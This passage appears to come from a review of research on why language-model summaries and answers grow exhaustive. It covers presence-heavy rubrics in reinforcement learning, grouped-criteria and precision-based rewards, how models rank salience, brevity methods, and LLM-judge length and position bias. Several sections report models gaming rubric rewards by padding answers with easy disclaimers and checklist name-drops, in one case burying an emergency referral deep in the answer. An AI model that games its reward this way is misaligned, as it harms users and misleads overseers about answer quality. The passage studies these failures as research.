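Higher coverage of the required content came with lower relevance, and which model looked better depended on the scoring method. The usual account of exhaustive summaries predicts this pattern, but none of the comparisons between human and model summaries showed it. Answers also grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778.

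But these ratings came from LLMs judging answers to medical questions. "Relevance" meant staying focused on the question, and the scale covered padding as well as drift, so one unnecessary sentence could lower both the relevance and conciseness scores. The judges were also told to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. Some of the preference for the untrained model may therefore reflect errors rather than excess detail, although conciseness scores fell more than three times as far as correctness scores.

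### Presence and absence

Mahmoud and colleagues had an LLM classify all 12,956 rubric criteria for the 500 questions. Presence-based criteria, which a response meets by containing something, carried 90.2% of the weight. Examples include listing at least three symptoms, stating a particular fact, and advising the user to see a doctor. Absence-based criteria, which penalise errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%. The remaining 1.1% fitted neither category.

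Rubrics reward inclusion because someone writing one can list the facts an answer should contain, but can't list every way it might be bloated, misleading or off the point.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes one of RubricHub's medical rubrics, which has 16 criteria for a one-line question about the usual age range for nursemaid's elbow, a childhood injury. Two criteria require the answer to be brief and to stick to the age range. Others require a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, a section titled "Upper Age Limit", the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two medical names for the condition, each used at least twice. A parent would probably be happy with one sentence. But a model in training can still earn credit for the other 14 criteria when its answer fails the two about brevity.

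In the run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the weighted share of presence-based criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers, which are very easy for a model to add. The share rose only from 21.1% to 33.7% for criteria that required a specific factual statement, which made up almost half of the total weight.

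A similar pattern appears among answers to the same question from different stages of training. Longer answers tended to meet more presence-based criteria (a correlation of 0.53) but not more absence-based ones (−0.005). Answers that met more presence-based criteria also contained more false claims, though the proportion of claims that were false was no higher. The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims.

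Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational. They didn't train a second model on a more balanced rubric, so they can't say that the imbalance caused the loss of quality. They also trained only one model per setting, and humans checked only how well the judges apply criteria, not the overall preferences.

Their follow-up on HealthBench is also inconclusive. Absence-based criteria have 22.5% of the weight there, and scores fell less, by 1.38 points for conciseness and 0.27 for relevance. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's more balanced rubrics. But the model had trained on RubricHub's rubrics, and the judges gave these ratings without seeing any rubric, so HealthBench's balance had no obvious way to affect them. The smaller falls seem more likely to be due to a difference in the questions.

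### Making criteria hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* starts from the same reversal but attributes it to adding up rubric scores. Its main experiments trained Qwen3-4B, another small model, on RubricHub's medical questions three times, with different random seeds. It then scored the answers in two ways on HealthBench. "Coverage" was the score on criteria specific to each question, so it means coverage of a rubric, not of a source text. "Appropriateness" was the score on a separate set of physician-agreed criteria for whether the answer gets the important decision right for this user. Training used neither set. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both, and it agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on the benchmark's own measure).

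Training with the ordinary sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Average length rose from about 3,000 characters to 11,700.

The paper's examples show how extra content can do harm even when it is true. In one emergency, the trained model's advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. In another case, the user wrote only "My baby has a fever". The model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One was that an emergency referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it could distract the user from seeking care.

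The proposed explanation is that an ordinary sum gives each criterion a fixed amount of credit, however hard it is to meet. A rubric may give a reminder to drink plenty of water the same weight as telling the right patients to go to hospital, though only the second takes clinical judgement. A model that maximises its expected reward will therefore favour the reminders.

This can be checked without training anything. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 0 to 100:

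- Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it added 7.3 points.
- Recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test added 0.3.
- Deleting the most important advice cost 0.9.
- Rewording the answer without changing its meaning added 1.1.

Removing the key advice thus had little effect on the reward, since rewording alone changed it as much. In a later version of the test, adding correct and relevant material that no criterion required raised the reward by 22.7 points, which suggests that the judge credited the additions towards criteria they only loosely matched. Exhaustive detail raised the reward far more than name-dropping did.

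The paper's remedy is to score the criteria in groups. Before training, an LLM sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding what to do next. A response earns a group's total weight if it meets every criterion in the group, and nothing otherwise. The LLM also rewrites each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, which names something that loses the response all credit for the group, such as delaying urgent care.

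One of the training questions comes from a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its original rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. The new version has four weighted groups: recognising the emergency (59), possible causes (118), examinations and tests (36), and clear communication (20). An answer that presents the situation as non-urgent loses all 59 points for recognising the emergency, even if it discusses whiplash in detail.

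In the warehouse example, the first three criteria could form a group about what happened and why, and the last three a group about the response and the closure. Summary A would still earn 9/15. The cut version of Summary B doesn't give the cause, so it would lose its credit for the date and the hospital and fall to 6/15.

The table gives the main results for medical questions, averaged over three seeds for the trained models.

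| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Ordinary sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Ordinary sum, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Ordinary sum, with critical criteria weighted more | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Ordinary sum, plus one criterion about scope | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
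| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Rewritten groups, plus one criterion about scope | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The full method did slightly better and also had higher coverage than the ordinary sum. The model trained this way answered the message about the baby's fever in 5,277 characters and met both of the physicians' criteria.

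The all-or-nothing rule isn't essential. A judge that read the whole checklist and gave one overall score produced almost the same result, as did a version that gave partial credit for each group. None of these rewards scores every criterion separately and adds up the results. But group scores are still added together, so extra material can still raise the reward. A model trained with the full method scored 17 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained model, and its answers were more than three times as long.

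### Weighing the explanations

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls length "the vehicle, not the cause". A lower length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness, so shortening answers isn't enough to fix a model trained to collect easy points. Length may still be part of the cause, because the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. But the grouped model wrote much longer answers than the length-limited one and scored almost ten points higher, so the content of the answers mattered too.

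It also didn't help to triple the weight of critical criteria while giving duplicates and formatting requirements no weight.

The result for the single criterion about scope fits the paper's argument less well. This criterion required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding it to the ordinary sum raised appropriateness by 8.2 points, nearly as much as the 8.9 from grouping the original criteria. This supports the diagnosis by Mahmoud and colleagues that the rubrics leave out important faults. The paper gives the result little weight because the criterion closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check. That is a fair reason not to count the criterion as part of the method, but the result still shows that an ordinary sum works better when it includes a criterion that penalizes surplus material.

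The added criterion's weight was the rubric's original total divided by the number of groups, so with two to five groups it made up between a sixth and a third of the new total. That is far more than the 8.6% for all the absence-based criteria in the analysis by Mahmoud and colleagues. A brevity criterion with a small weight might have much less effect.

The rewritten groups and the scope criterion together reached 43.1, more than either did alone, which suggests that both faults contribute. How much each contributes probably depends on the subject. For science questions, grouping the original criteria recovered only about 3 of the 11 points lost, while rewriting them as groups recovered 7.5.

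*Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem in terms of recall and precision. The weighted share of criteria met is a form of recall, so the paper adds a precision score. An LLM splits the response into units of about a sentence, and precision is the share of units that are both factually correct and necessary for meeting the criteria. The score divides one point of credit per criterion among all the units that address it, so repeating a fact reduces the credit each unit gets. FineSurE's conciseness score doesn't divide credit this way.

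The reward is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low. With equal weights, a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1 give a harmonic mean of 0.18, although their plain average is 0.5.

Ryu and colleagues used the same base model and medical questions as Mahmoud and colleagues. Their reward made answers 2.6 times shorter than the ordinary reward did, with similar coverage of the rubric. Judging without a rubric, GPT-5.4 chose the model trained with the ordinary reward over the untrained model 10.6% of the time, and the model trained with the new reward over the untrained model 68.0% of the time.

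This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the reward and the answers improved. But it doesn't show which of the two diagnoses is right. The precision score adds the missing penalty, and the harmonic mean stops high recall from making up for low precision. Some of the improvement must also come from penalizing false claims. And the LLM that judged necessity during training agreed only moderately with stronger models, which suggests that deciding what a reader could do without is still the hard part.

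Compensation also arises in work on other problems. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, observe that a weighted sum treats all gains as "mutually compensatory". When they train a model to answer questions about images, a response that fails any essential criterion gets no reward. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) argues that a plain checklist ignores how criteria depend on each other. For instance, an answer might earn credit for giving the correct dose of a drug that the patient shouldn't take.

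Rubric Dropout, a simpler remedy, ignores a random selection of the criteria at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion isn't always rewarded. Yang and colleagues tested it on models with up to 8 billion parameters, again on medical and science questions. A stronger judge's scores on new questions rose by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science, and dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best. Without dropout, answers from late in training consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and all the science answers from that stage ran to the length limit. But the stronger judge also scored against rubrics, so the gains show that answers met more criteria, not that they contained less unnecessary material.

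### From medical answers to summaries

The same arithmetic applies to summaries. A list of key facts is a presence-based rubric, and the share of those facts that a summary includes is the same kind of reward. A model trained only on that share loses nothing by adding a true but unneeded detail, and it gains if the detail is on the list.

At least one team has planned for this in training a summariser. *SUMONE* (2026) describes a model that condenses an AI agent's history so that the agent can use it later. The reward depends on how well hidden parts of the history can be reconstructed. The paper warns that this alone "may favor overly long summaries", and subtracts a penalty for length:

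reward = reconstruction quality − λ × (summary length / maximum length),

where λ sets how much length costs. Reconstruction quality already includes a precision score, but that is the precision of the reconstructed text. A summary that copied most of the history could have high precision and high recall, so only the penalty discourages it.

Other findings may apply less well to summarisation. A model answering a medical question relies on what it learned in training, and each extra claim adds a risk of error. A summariser can copy true details from its source, so a rubric that rewards inclusion might reduce accuracy less, though it could reduce conciseness just as much.

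The harm also depends on the task. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports a smaller test in four areas. Answers were scored on whether they dealt with the main request first, suited the user, avoided unhelpful or repeated material, and separated fact from uncertainty. Training with the ordinary sum lowered this score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general conversation, but raised it by 16.0 in writing tasks. The paper doesn't establish why. Summarising is a kind of writing, but it depends on leaving things out in a way that a story or an essay doesn't, so it's hard to say whether the gain in writing or the losses elsewhere better predict the effect on summaries.

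Judges can also disagree about whether the fuller answer is worse. When two models compared science answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answers in nearly 99% of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in about 90%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro apparently gave more weight to completeness relative to length than GPT-5.6-luna did.

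There is less evidence about leading models. The ordinary sum did similar damage to a model with 8 billion parameters, cutting appropriateness from 62.5 to 29.5, but that model is still small. Mahmoud and colleagues used the weak verifier to train versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of undeserved new credit grew by about 25 points at every size. They don't report conciseness ratings for the larger versions. A much more capable model might meet the difficult criteria directly and gain less from the easy ones, though it would also be better at finding easy ones to meet.

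*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists "verbosity exploitation" among the ways a model can exploit a rubric. It also reports that the technical documents for Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 all describe rubric-like criteria, but that these practices are often only partly documented. Outsiders can't tell how strongly training on these criteria favours inclusion without knowing the criteria's weights and any penalties for length.

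GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 gave short answers on YapBench, which suggests that some leading developers limit verbosity, at least on trivial questions. Rubric training could partly explain why GPT-5 and gpt-oss wrote such long summaries, but so could training on human preferences or a deliberate choice by OpenAI.

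## How well models choose what to leave out

A model may write an exhaustive summary because it can't rank facts by importance, or because nothing in its training or prompt leads it to leave any out. A word limit should be enough to get a good short summary from a model that can rank facts, but a model that can't will omit the wrong ones.

### What survives a word limit

In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues studied how models rank information by importance. They asked 13 models, the newest of which was GPT-4o, to summarise documents in up to 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. If a model drops the least important information first, its shortest summaries contain the information it ranks highest.

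The documents were 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from papers on language technology, 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers, and 90 meeting transcripts. For each type, the researchers used an LLM to write questions that summaries typically answer, such as what a trial's main treatment was. After they merged duplicates, 10 to 21 questions remained per type. A model then answered each question from the full document and split the answer into separate claims. A summary's score for a question is the share of those claims it contains, so a summary with two of an answer's five claims scores 0.4.

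The models had a clear order of priority when summarizing trials. Even 10-word summaries included the focus of the study and the condition being treated, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. Only 26% of the abstracts reported side effects, but the summaries of those abstracts mentioned them fairly consistently, so the order did not simply follow how common a topic was.

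The models were also consistent from one run to the next. When a model summarised the same documents five times, its choices of claims agreed at about 0.75 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.98 between runs in how the questions ranked, but summaries made of randomly chosen text reached 0.92, because averaging over a hundred or more documents makes almost any method look stable.

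To test whether people would make the same choices, Trienes and colleagues had 18 experts rate the importance of each question from 1 to 5. On average, these ratings had a correlation of only 0.24 with what the models kept in their 200-word summaries, compared with 0.22 for random text.

The results behind that average vary widely by type of document. The table gives the range across the models with separate results (four models for meetings and six for the other types).

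| Documents | Experts with one another | Models with experts | Random text with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | 0.60 | 0.51 to 0.59 | 0.16 |
| Clinical trial abstracts | 0.46 | 0.24 to 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Related-work sections | 0.26 | 0.23 to 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Astrophysics discussions | 0.16 | 0.25 to 0.31 | 0.11 |

On meetings, these four models agreed with the experts almost as well as the experts agreed with one another. The four may not be typical, because the paper's overall average for meetings is much lower, at 0.31. On related work and astrophysics, the experts barely agreed among themselves, so there was little consensus for a model to match. Poor selection is clearest on the trial abstracts, where the physicians agreed moderately well with one another but the models matched them no better than random text did.

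For trials, the models tended to keep recommendations and drop numerical results, though physicians considered the results more important. The physicians gave statistically significant results the top rating of 5, while the models' summaries corresponded to a rating of 2.5. The physicians rated implications and recommendations 2.0 on average, and one said that drawing conclusions was the reader's job. The models' summaries corresponded to a rating of 4.6 for the same content.

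Trienes and colleagues also asked the models to rate the questions. On the three types of document with both results, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.44 to 0.56, while its summaries correlated with them at only 0.24 or 0.25. GPT-4o therefore seems to have been better at judging what experts value than its summaries suggest. If so, inability doesn't fully explain the problem, and a prompt that states the priorities might help.

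These results are limited evidence of how well models choose what to leave out. The experts rated questions for a type of document, not the contents of particular documents, and the researchers warn that such ratings may not reflect how people actually write summaries. Summarizing a 290-word abstract in 200 words requires few choices, although for the trials, the shorter summaries matched the experts' ratings about equally well.

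### Asking models to choose

Newer models can be very selective when asked to choose content. In *The Sum of All Summaries*, Ai, Thronson and colleagues (2026) split 32 documents into clauses and asked three models to pick those that best described the content. The documents ranged from courtroom transcripts to travel guides, and each had five summaries written by people. A clause counted as important if annotators had matched it to at least one of these summaries.

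| Model | Precision, no example | Recall, no example | Precision, one example | Recall, one example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.29 |

With no example to follow, GPT-5.6 Terra picked few clauses, and about three quarters of its picks were in at least one of the five human summaries. It missed many of the clauses in those summaries, but this isn't necessarily a fault, since five summaries together mention more than any one would. After seeing one document of the same genre with the important clauses marked, it picked far more clauses, and a smaller share of them were in a human summary. How much a model includes therefore depends heavily on how it interprets the task. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning to save money, which may have made the choices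 worse.

In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) applied the shrinking-length method to a different task, answering contested questions such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They tested eight models with limits of 50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000 words, and with no limit, and checked each answer against a list of key points that a professional debater had written for both sides. On average, every model stayed within every limit.

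The most useful result for summaries is that a word limit well above a model's usual length seems to make it write more. The models averaged between 181 and 441 words with no limit, and every one of them wrote 1.4 to 2.1 times as much with a limit of 1,000. Even then, no model made more than 58.4% of the key points, so the longer answers were far from exhaustive.

For each model, between 13% and 22% of the key points on the list appeared in at least half of its answers at every one of the four shorter length limits. All eight models kept libertarian points more reliably than authoritarian ones, and left-wing points more reliably than right-wing ones, after allowing for a slight imbalance in the list. A summariser could skew a document in the same way without stating anything false, though this experiment didn't involve summarising.

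Models leave things out when space is short or when the task is to choose, so an inability to rank information is at most part of the reason for exhaustive summaries. But human summaries scored higher on informativeness in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, which suggests that models' choices can still be worse than a person's. The LLM judges in that study also preferred the human summaries overall, choosing them in 70% to 95% of comparisons with each model.

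### The unstated reader

When a prompt names no reader or purpose, there is an argument for including almost everything. A missing fact may cost the reader a good deal, while an unneeded one costs a few seconds, so a writer who doesn't know the reader should include a fact whenever

*p* × cost of a missing fact > (1 − *p*) × cost of an unneeded fact,

where *p* is the chance that the reader needs it. If a missing fact costs ten times as much as an unneeded one, the writer should include anything with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being needed. Suppose that one in ten people who ask for a summary of the ammonia report is an insurer. The frozen peas then belong in the summary, even though nine readers in ten have no use for them. Once the writer knows that the reader is a manager, *p* drops to nearly zero and the peas can go.

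This argument concerns what would be sensible and doesn't establish why models behave as they do. If omissions lower a summary's rating more than unnecessary detail does, training on those ratings would produce the same habit without the model calculating anything. The Reddit experiment gives some reason to think that omissions do lower ratings more.

The argument is weaker for a chat model than for a printed report, because someone who gets a short summary in a chat can ask for more. That makes an omission less harmful, but only if the reader knows that something is missing. The argument also doesn't explain why many models wrote shorter summaries of novels than Wikipedia's editors did.

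If hedging explains much of the surplus, telling a model who the reader is should change which facts it selects. In the closest test of this, Cachola and colleagues gave models a profile of each volunteer. For each question, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote one summary with the profile and one without, and the volunteer compared the four in a knockout tournament. Summaries written with the profile won 63.2% of the finals that had a clear winner.

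Some of those finals compared different models, so the profile was not the only difference. When both summaries in a first-round match came from the same model, the one written with the profile won 57.3% of the time, which could easily be chance. The benefit was also smaller for Llama, the weaker model. More importantly, the volunteers reported only which summary they preferred, so we can't tell whether the profile changed the facts, the wording or the level of explanation.

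The evidence that a stated purpose changes what gets selected is stronger for people than for models. The news annotators agreed with each other far more once they were given set questions to answer. GPT-4o wrote concise discharge summaries at the Dutch hospital when told to leave out routine details, but nobody ran the same model without that instruction, so the evidence that the instruction mattered is only suggestive.

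Some developers already design systems as if the argument were correct. *Nomad* (2026) describes a system that explores data and reports what it finds. The system infers who the reader is from the user's goal, writes a description of that reader's concerns, and keeps only the information that fits them. The design alone is not evidence that this improves the selection.

A simple, direct test would be to have a model summarise the same report for a manager, for an insurer and for no specified reader, then count the facts that differ between the summaries. If hedging is the main cause, the summary for no specified reader should contain most of what is in the other two.

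### Making a model brief

In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) told three small open-weight models to answer within about 200 words, put the most important information first, cover every part of the request and avoid repetition. They used 330 general questions, so the results are about answers rather than summaries.

The instruction alone cut the number of tokens by 45%, but the reduction ranged from 17.5% for Mistral 7B to 68.4% for Qwen2.5 3B. The researchers also built MinimalLM, which combines the instruction with a mechanism for ending answers early. Once an answer passes a certain length, the mechanism raises the chance that the model stops, but only at the end of a sentence or a closed block of text. An LLM judge scored the answers from 1 to 10 and marked those that were cut off or missed something the user had asked for.

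| Method | Tokens removed | Judged incomplete | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged answer | 0% | 14.7% | 8.42 |
| Instruction only | 45.3% | 22.0% | 8.07 |
| Early stopping only, at any point | 32.6% | 55.2% | 7.51 |
| MinimalLM | 47.6% | 23.4% | 8.04 |
| Unchanged answer, cut to MinimalLM's length | 47.6% | 89% | 6.46 |

Asking for brevity did almost as well as the full system and much better than cutting off the end of a long answer. It also led the judge to mark more answers as incomplete than before, but the judge tended to report missing parts that human readers didn't. People who read 24 of MinimalLM's answers found none incomplete.

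A fixed word target doesn't suit every request, because it can lengthen an answer that would otherwise be short. MinimalLM's answer to one mathematics question grew from 183 tokens to 260, apparently because the model wrote towards the 200-word target. The 1,000-word limit in the study by Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan had the same effect.

*Beyond Truncation* (Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by the same team, sets a harder test. It argues that a method for reducing verbosity should keep more of the original answer's content than cutting that answer off at the same length would. Otherwise, the method has shortened the answer without selecting what to keep.

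Their own early-stopping method failed this test, although it had passed a standard check of similarity to the original. It removed between 20% and 34% of tokens on new questions, and the researchers proved that its output is always the beginning of the original answer. In a sample they examined closely, it removed 56 sentences with new content and none of the 12 redundant ones. They then tried 23 families of methods that need no further training, including asking for concision, choosing the best of several answers and deleting individual clauses. None selected content better than cutting the text off. Only the methods that control when to stop literally truncate the answer. Most of the others did no better than truncation, answered a narrower question, or substituted different content.

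The test can make brevity instructions look worse than they are, because it measures how much of the original answer is kept. A model that drops trivia and writes a better short answer loses marks for it. In *Say Less, Mean Better*, MinimalLM's answers kept 37% of the original content, compared with 58% for answers cut to the same length, yet the judge scored MinimalLM's answers much higher. The models had written new, shorter answers instead of trimming the old ones. A fairer test of a summary would compare it with a list of key facts chosen for a particular reader.

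*Beyond Truncation* tested whether a model could identify which of its own sentences were redundant, and the model did no better than chance. But there was little redundancy to find, since only 2% to 6% of sentences in ordinary answers restated something. Most of the length of such answers must therefore come from new material or padding.

Even restatements were hard to remove safely. The researchers built a filter that hid a sentence if the text already shown implied it. In a test on 670 prompts, people read 936 of the hidden sentences and judged that hiding them had harmed the answer in 59% of cases. In a list of baby names, for example, the filter showed "It is a unisex name" for the first name it applied to but hid it for later ones, so readers couldn't tell which of the others were unisex. A more cautious version removed only about 1% of the text and still did harm about one time in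 ten. Neither version removed summaries that users had requested.

Developers offer their own length controls. For example, OpenAI's API for GPT-5 has a verbosity setting with low, medium and high levels. Users can request a shorter or longer response with a setting like this, but it doesn't specify what to keep, so the model still chooses what to leave out.

### Fewer facts or fewer words

A model can shorten a summary by leaving out facts or by using fewer words for each one. Chain of Density, a prompting method that Griffin Adams and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the second approach. GPT-4 writes a wordy summary of a news article, then repeatedly rewrites it to add missing names and other specifics without making it longer. Readers preferred summaries denser than GPT-4's usual ones, but not the densest. The method dates from a time when models' summaries often had too few specifics,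 and today's models may instead need prompting to leave some out.

Suppose a summary says that "a corroded valve that had missed its last inspection caused the leak". To save space, a model could write "missed-inspection valve corrosion caused the leak". This halves the word count and keeps every fact, so coverage stays the same, but the sentence is harder to read.

Leading models may write prose that is too hard to read. For *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) collected chats, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models and counted features that psychologists associate with difficult reading, such as strings of three or more nouns, long gaps between related words, and rare word pairs. All nine models used more rare word pairs than human writers did. They also more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living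 one, as when an error "bites". Most also used more noun strings.

The researchers had software translate each sentence into Japanese and back to check whether plainer wording was available. Most of the difficult features became rarer, although translation tends to make the wording of any text more ordinary. The changes were smaller for single-response essays than for long conversations, so a one-off summary might have less of this problem than a coding session.

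Clark and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code is partly responsible, because it rewards correct answers and puts little weight on readability. They tested one possible mechanism by training a small model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each description had two correct wordings, one slightly shorter, such as a sentence with or without an optional "that". When training included a length penalty and nothing kept the model close to its original behaviour, it used the shorter wording almost every time. People vary the wording to suit the context. The model also came to prefer the shorter wording in other phrases with an optional "that", but in only one of four unrelated constructions.

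A model could learn from preferences and rubrics to mention everything, and from other training to use as few words as possible. Its summaries would then contain too many facts, each stated too tersely. The experiment shows only that a length penalty can change grammar in a very small model. The researchers counted features of the text but did not test whether anyone understood it less well.

Terse wording may also save less reading time than the word count suggests, whereas leaving out an unneeded sentence saves all the time it would have taken to read. Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles without dropping any facts. The rewrites were 2.7% shorter on average, but a program trained on eye-tracking data predicted that reading them would take only 1.2% less time, because each word would take slightly longer.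 The more a rewrite shortened the article, the more the predicted time per word tended to rise. The differences in predicted time are small, and the predictions may be less accurate for a model's prose because the program was trained on data from people reading human-written text.

Models sometimes write only a little more densely than people. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal answers in Spanish, models elaborated more than the experts, especially on easy questions, but their prose was only slightly denser and within the normal range for readability. Developers also seem able to reduce density. In Clark and colleagues' 21 comparisons of difficult features, Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19.

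## How automatic judges respond to length

Researchers now use LLM judges for much of their summary rating, so a judge's length bias can determine whether an exhaustive summary scores well. A human reader might give the summary a low relevance score for its unnecessary detail, while a judge that favours long text could overlook that detail or even reward it.

A judge, like a human rater, may prefer the longer summary for the information it adds. To rule that out, researchers could compare Summary B from the ammonia example with a version cut to the eight sentences that carry a key fact. Both versions cover everything the managers need, so a judge that still chose the long one would be rewarding unnecessary sentences. Few experiments have made a similar comparison.

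Length also distorts older metrics. A longer summary has more chances to match words in the reference, which raises ROUGE's recall. Researchers adopted ROUGE F1, which combines recall with precision, to compare summaries of different lengths, but it still depends on length. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) generated headlines by copying the first words of a text. F1 peaked at about 18 words, where it was 4.2 points higher than for the eight-word version that researchers often used as a baseline. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), one system's summaries were about 40% longer than another's, yet their F1 scores were very similar. BARTScore and GPTScore use a language model to calculate how probable a summary's wording is. *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) found that, without a reference, they tended to score longer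 summaries higher, except for versions trained on one-sentence summaries.

### Comparing summaries of science news

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM judges on summaries of 200 articles from the Guardian's science section. The articles were published from July to October 2025, which reduces the chance that the models had seen them in training. Four open-weight models summarised each article. Four judges (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1) then compared every pair of summaries of the same article in both orders, giving 2,400 verdicts per judge.

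The judge had to choose the summary it preferred, but the prompt didn't define a good summary. Instructions can strongly affect this choice. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the judges reversed their preference when the rubric was removed.

When the judges compared first drafts, the longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, and winners were 13 to 14 words longer than losers on average. Zarei and colleagues then brought all the summaries to nearly the same length and repeated the comparisons. The longer summary now won about 57% of the time, and the average difference in length between winner and loser was about one word.

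They equalised the lengths with a loop called Divide-Verify-Refine, which works as follows:

1. The target is 10% of the article's length. A 900-word article gets a target of 90 words.
2. A model writes a summary, and a program counts the words. The summary passes if it is within 10% of the target, or between 81 and 99 words in this example.
3. If the summary fails, the model receives its word count, the target and the difference, and writes another draft. The feedback doesn't specify what to add or remove.
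4. After five failed drafts, the loop starts a new conversation with a stated limit of 80% of the target. Later restarts use 60%. The program still checks each draft against the true target.
5. After 100 drafts, the loop stops and keeps the closest one.

Only 4 of the 800 summaries reached the last step, and all four were within 17% of their targets. The models differed widely in how close their first drafts came to their targets.

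| Model | First drafts within 10% of target | Median length of first draft, relative to target | Average number of drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 60% | 93% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 50% | 91% | 4.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 20% | 77% | 2.8 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7% | 23% | 5.1 |

Most of the drafts that missed the target were shorter than it, which the prompt allowed by setting a limit of "at most" a given number of words. That wording may also explain why GPT-OSS-120b usually stayed close to its target here, while gpt-oss wrote far too much when Lyu and Ke asked for notes "around" a given length.

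The short drafts also make the 74% harder to interpret. GLM-4.5-Air was in half of the pairings, and its median draft was less than a quarter of the intended length. For a 900-word article, that would be about 21 words, compared with about 84 for GPT-OSS-120b. A judge could reasonably prefer the longer summary because it covers more.

The shorter summaries probably gained coverage as they grew, because the loop's feedback on drafts that were too short was to "include more important details". The fall from 74% to 57% could therefore mean that the judges had favoured length, content, or both. Zarei and colleagues collected no human ratings, so they can't say how often the judges chose the better summary, before or after the change. They also acknowledge that the loop guarantees a summary's length but not its content.

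The judges' bias toward a summary's position was easier to see when the two summaries were the same length. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed between 24% and 53% of their choices, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the summary next to the article had the advantage.

These inconsistencies fell by 44% to 65% when the judges could declare ties and had to analyse each summary before comparing them. In this test, the judges compared the summaries separately on four criteria, none of which measured conciseness. They were least consistent on informativeness, or which of two equally long summaries kept more of the important information. Even with both changes, swapping the order of the summaries changed the verdict on informativeness in a median of 43% of pairs, compared with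 4% for fluency.

### Using human choices as a baseline

Longer text may be better, so one way to test a judge for bias is to check whether it favours length more than people do. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, ran this check on chatbot conversations, not summaries. They first asked GPT-4 to compare answers to three creative writing prompts, such as a request for a blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 almost always chose the longer answer when the difference in length was large, but the longer answers may have been better.

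Saito and colleagues used pairs of conversations in which people had already chosen the more helpful assistant. The choices made by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 usually matched the human choice when people had preferred the longer response, but much less often when they had preferred the shorter one. Saito and colleagues turned this difference into a bias score, where zero means no bias. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

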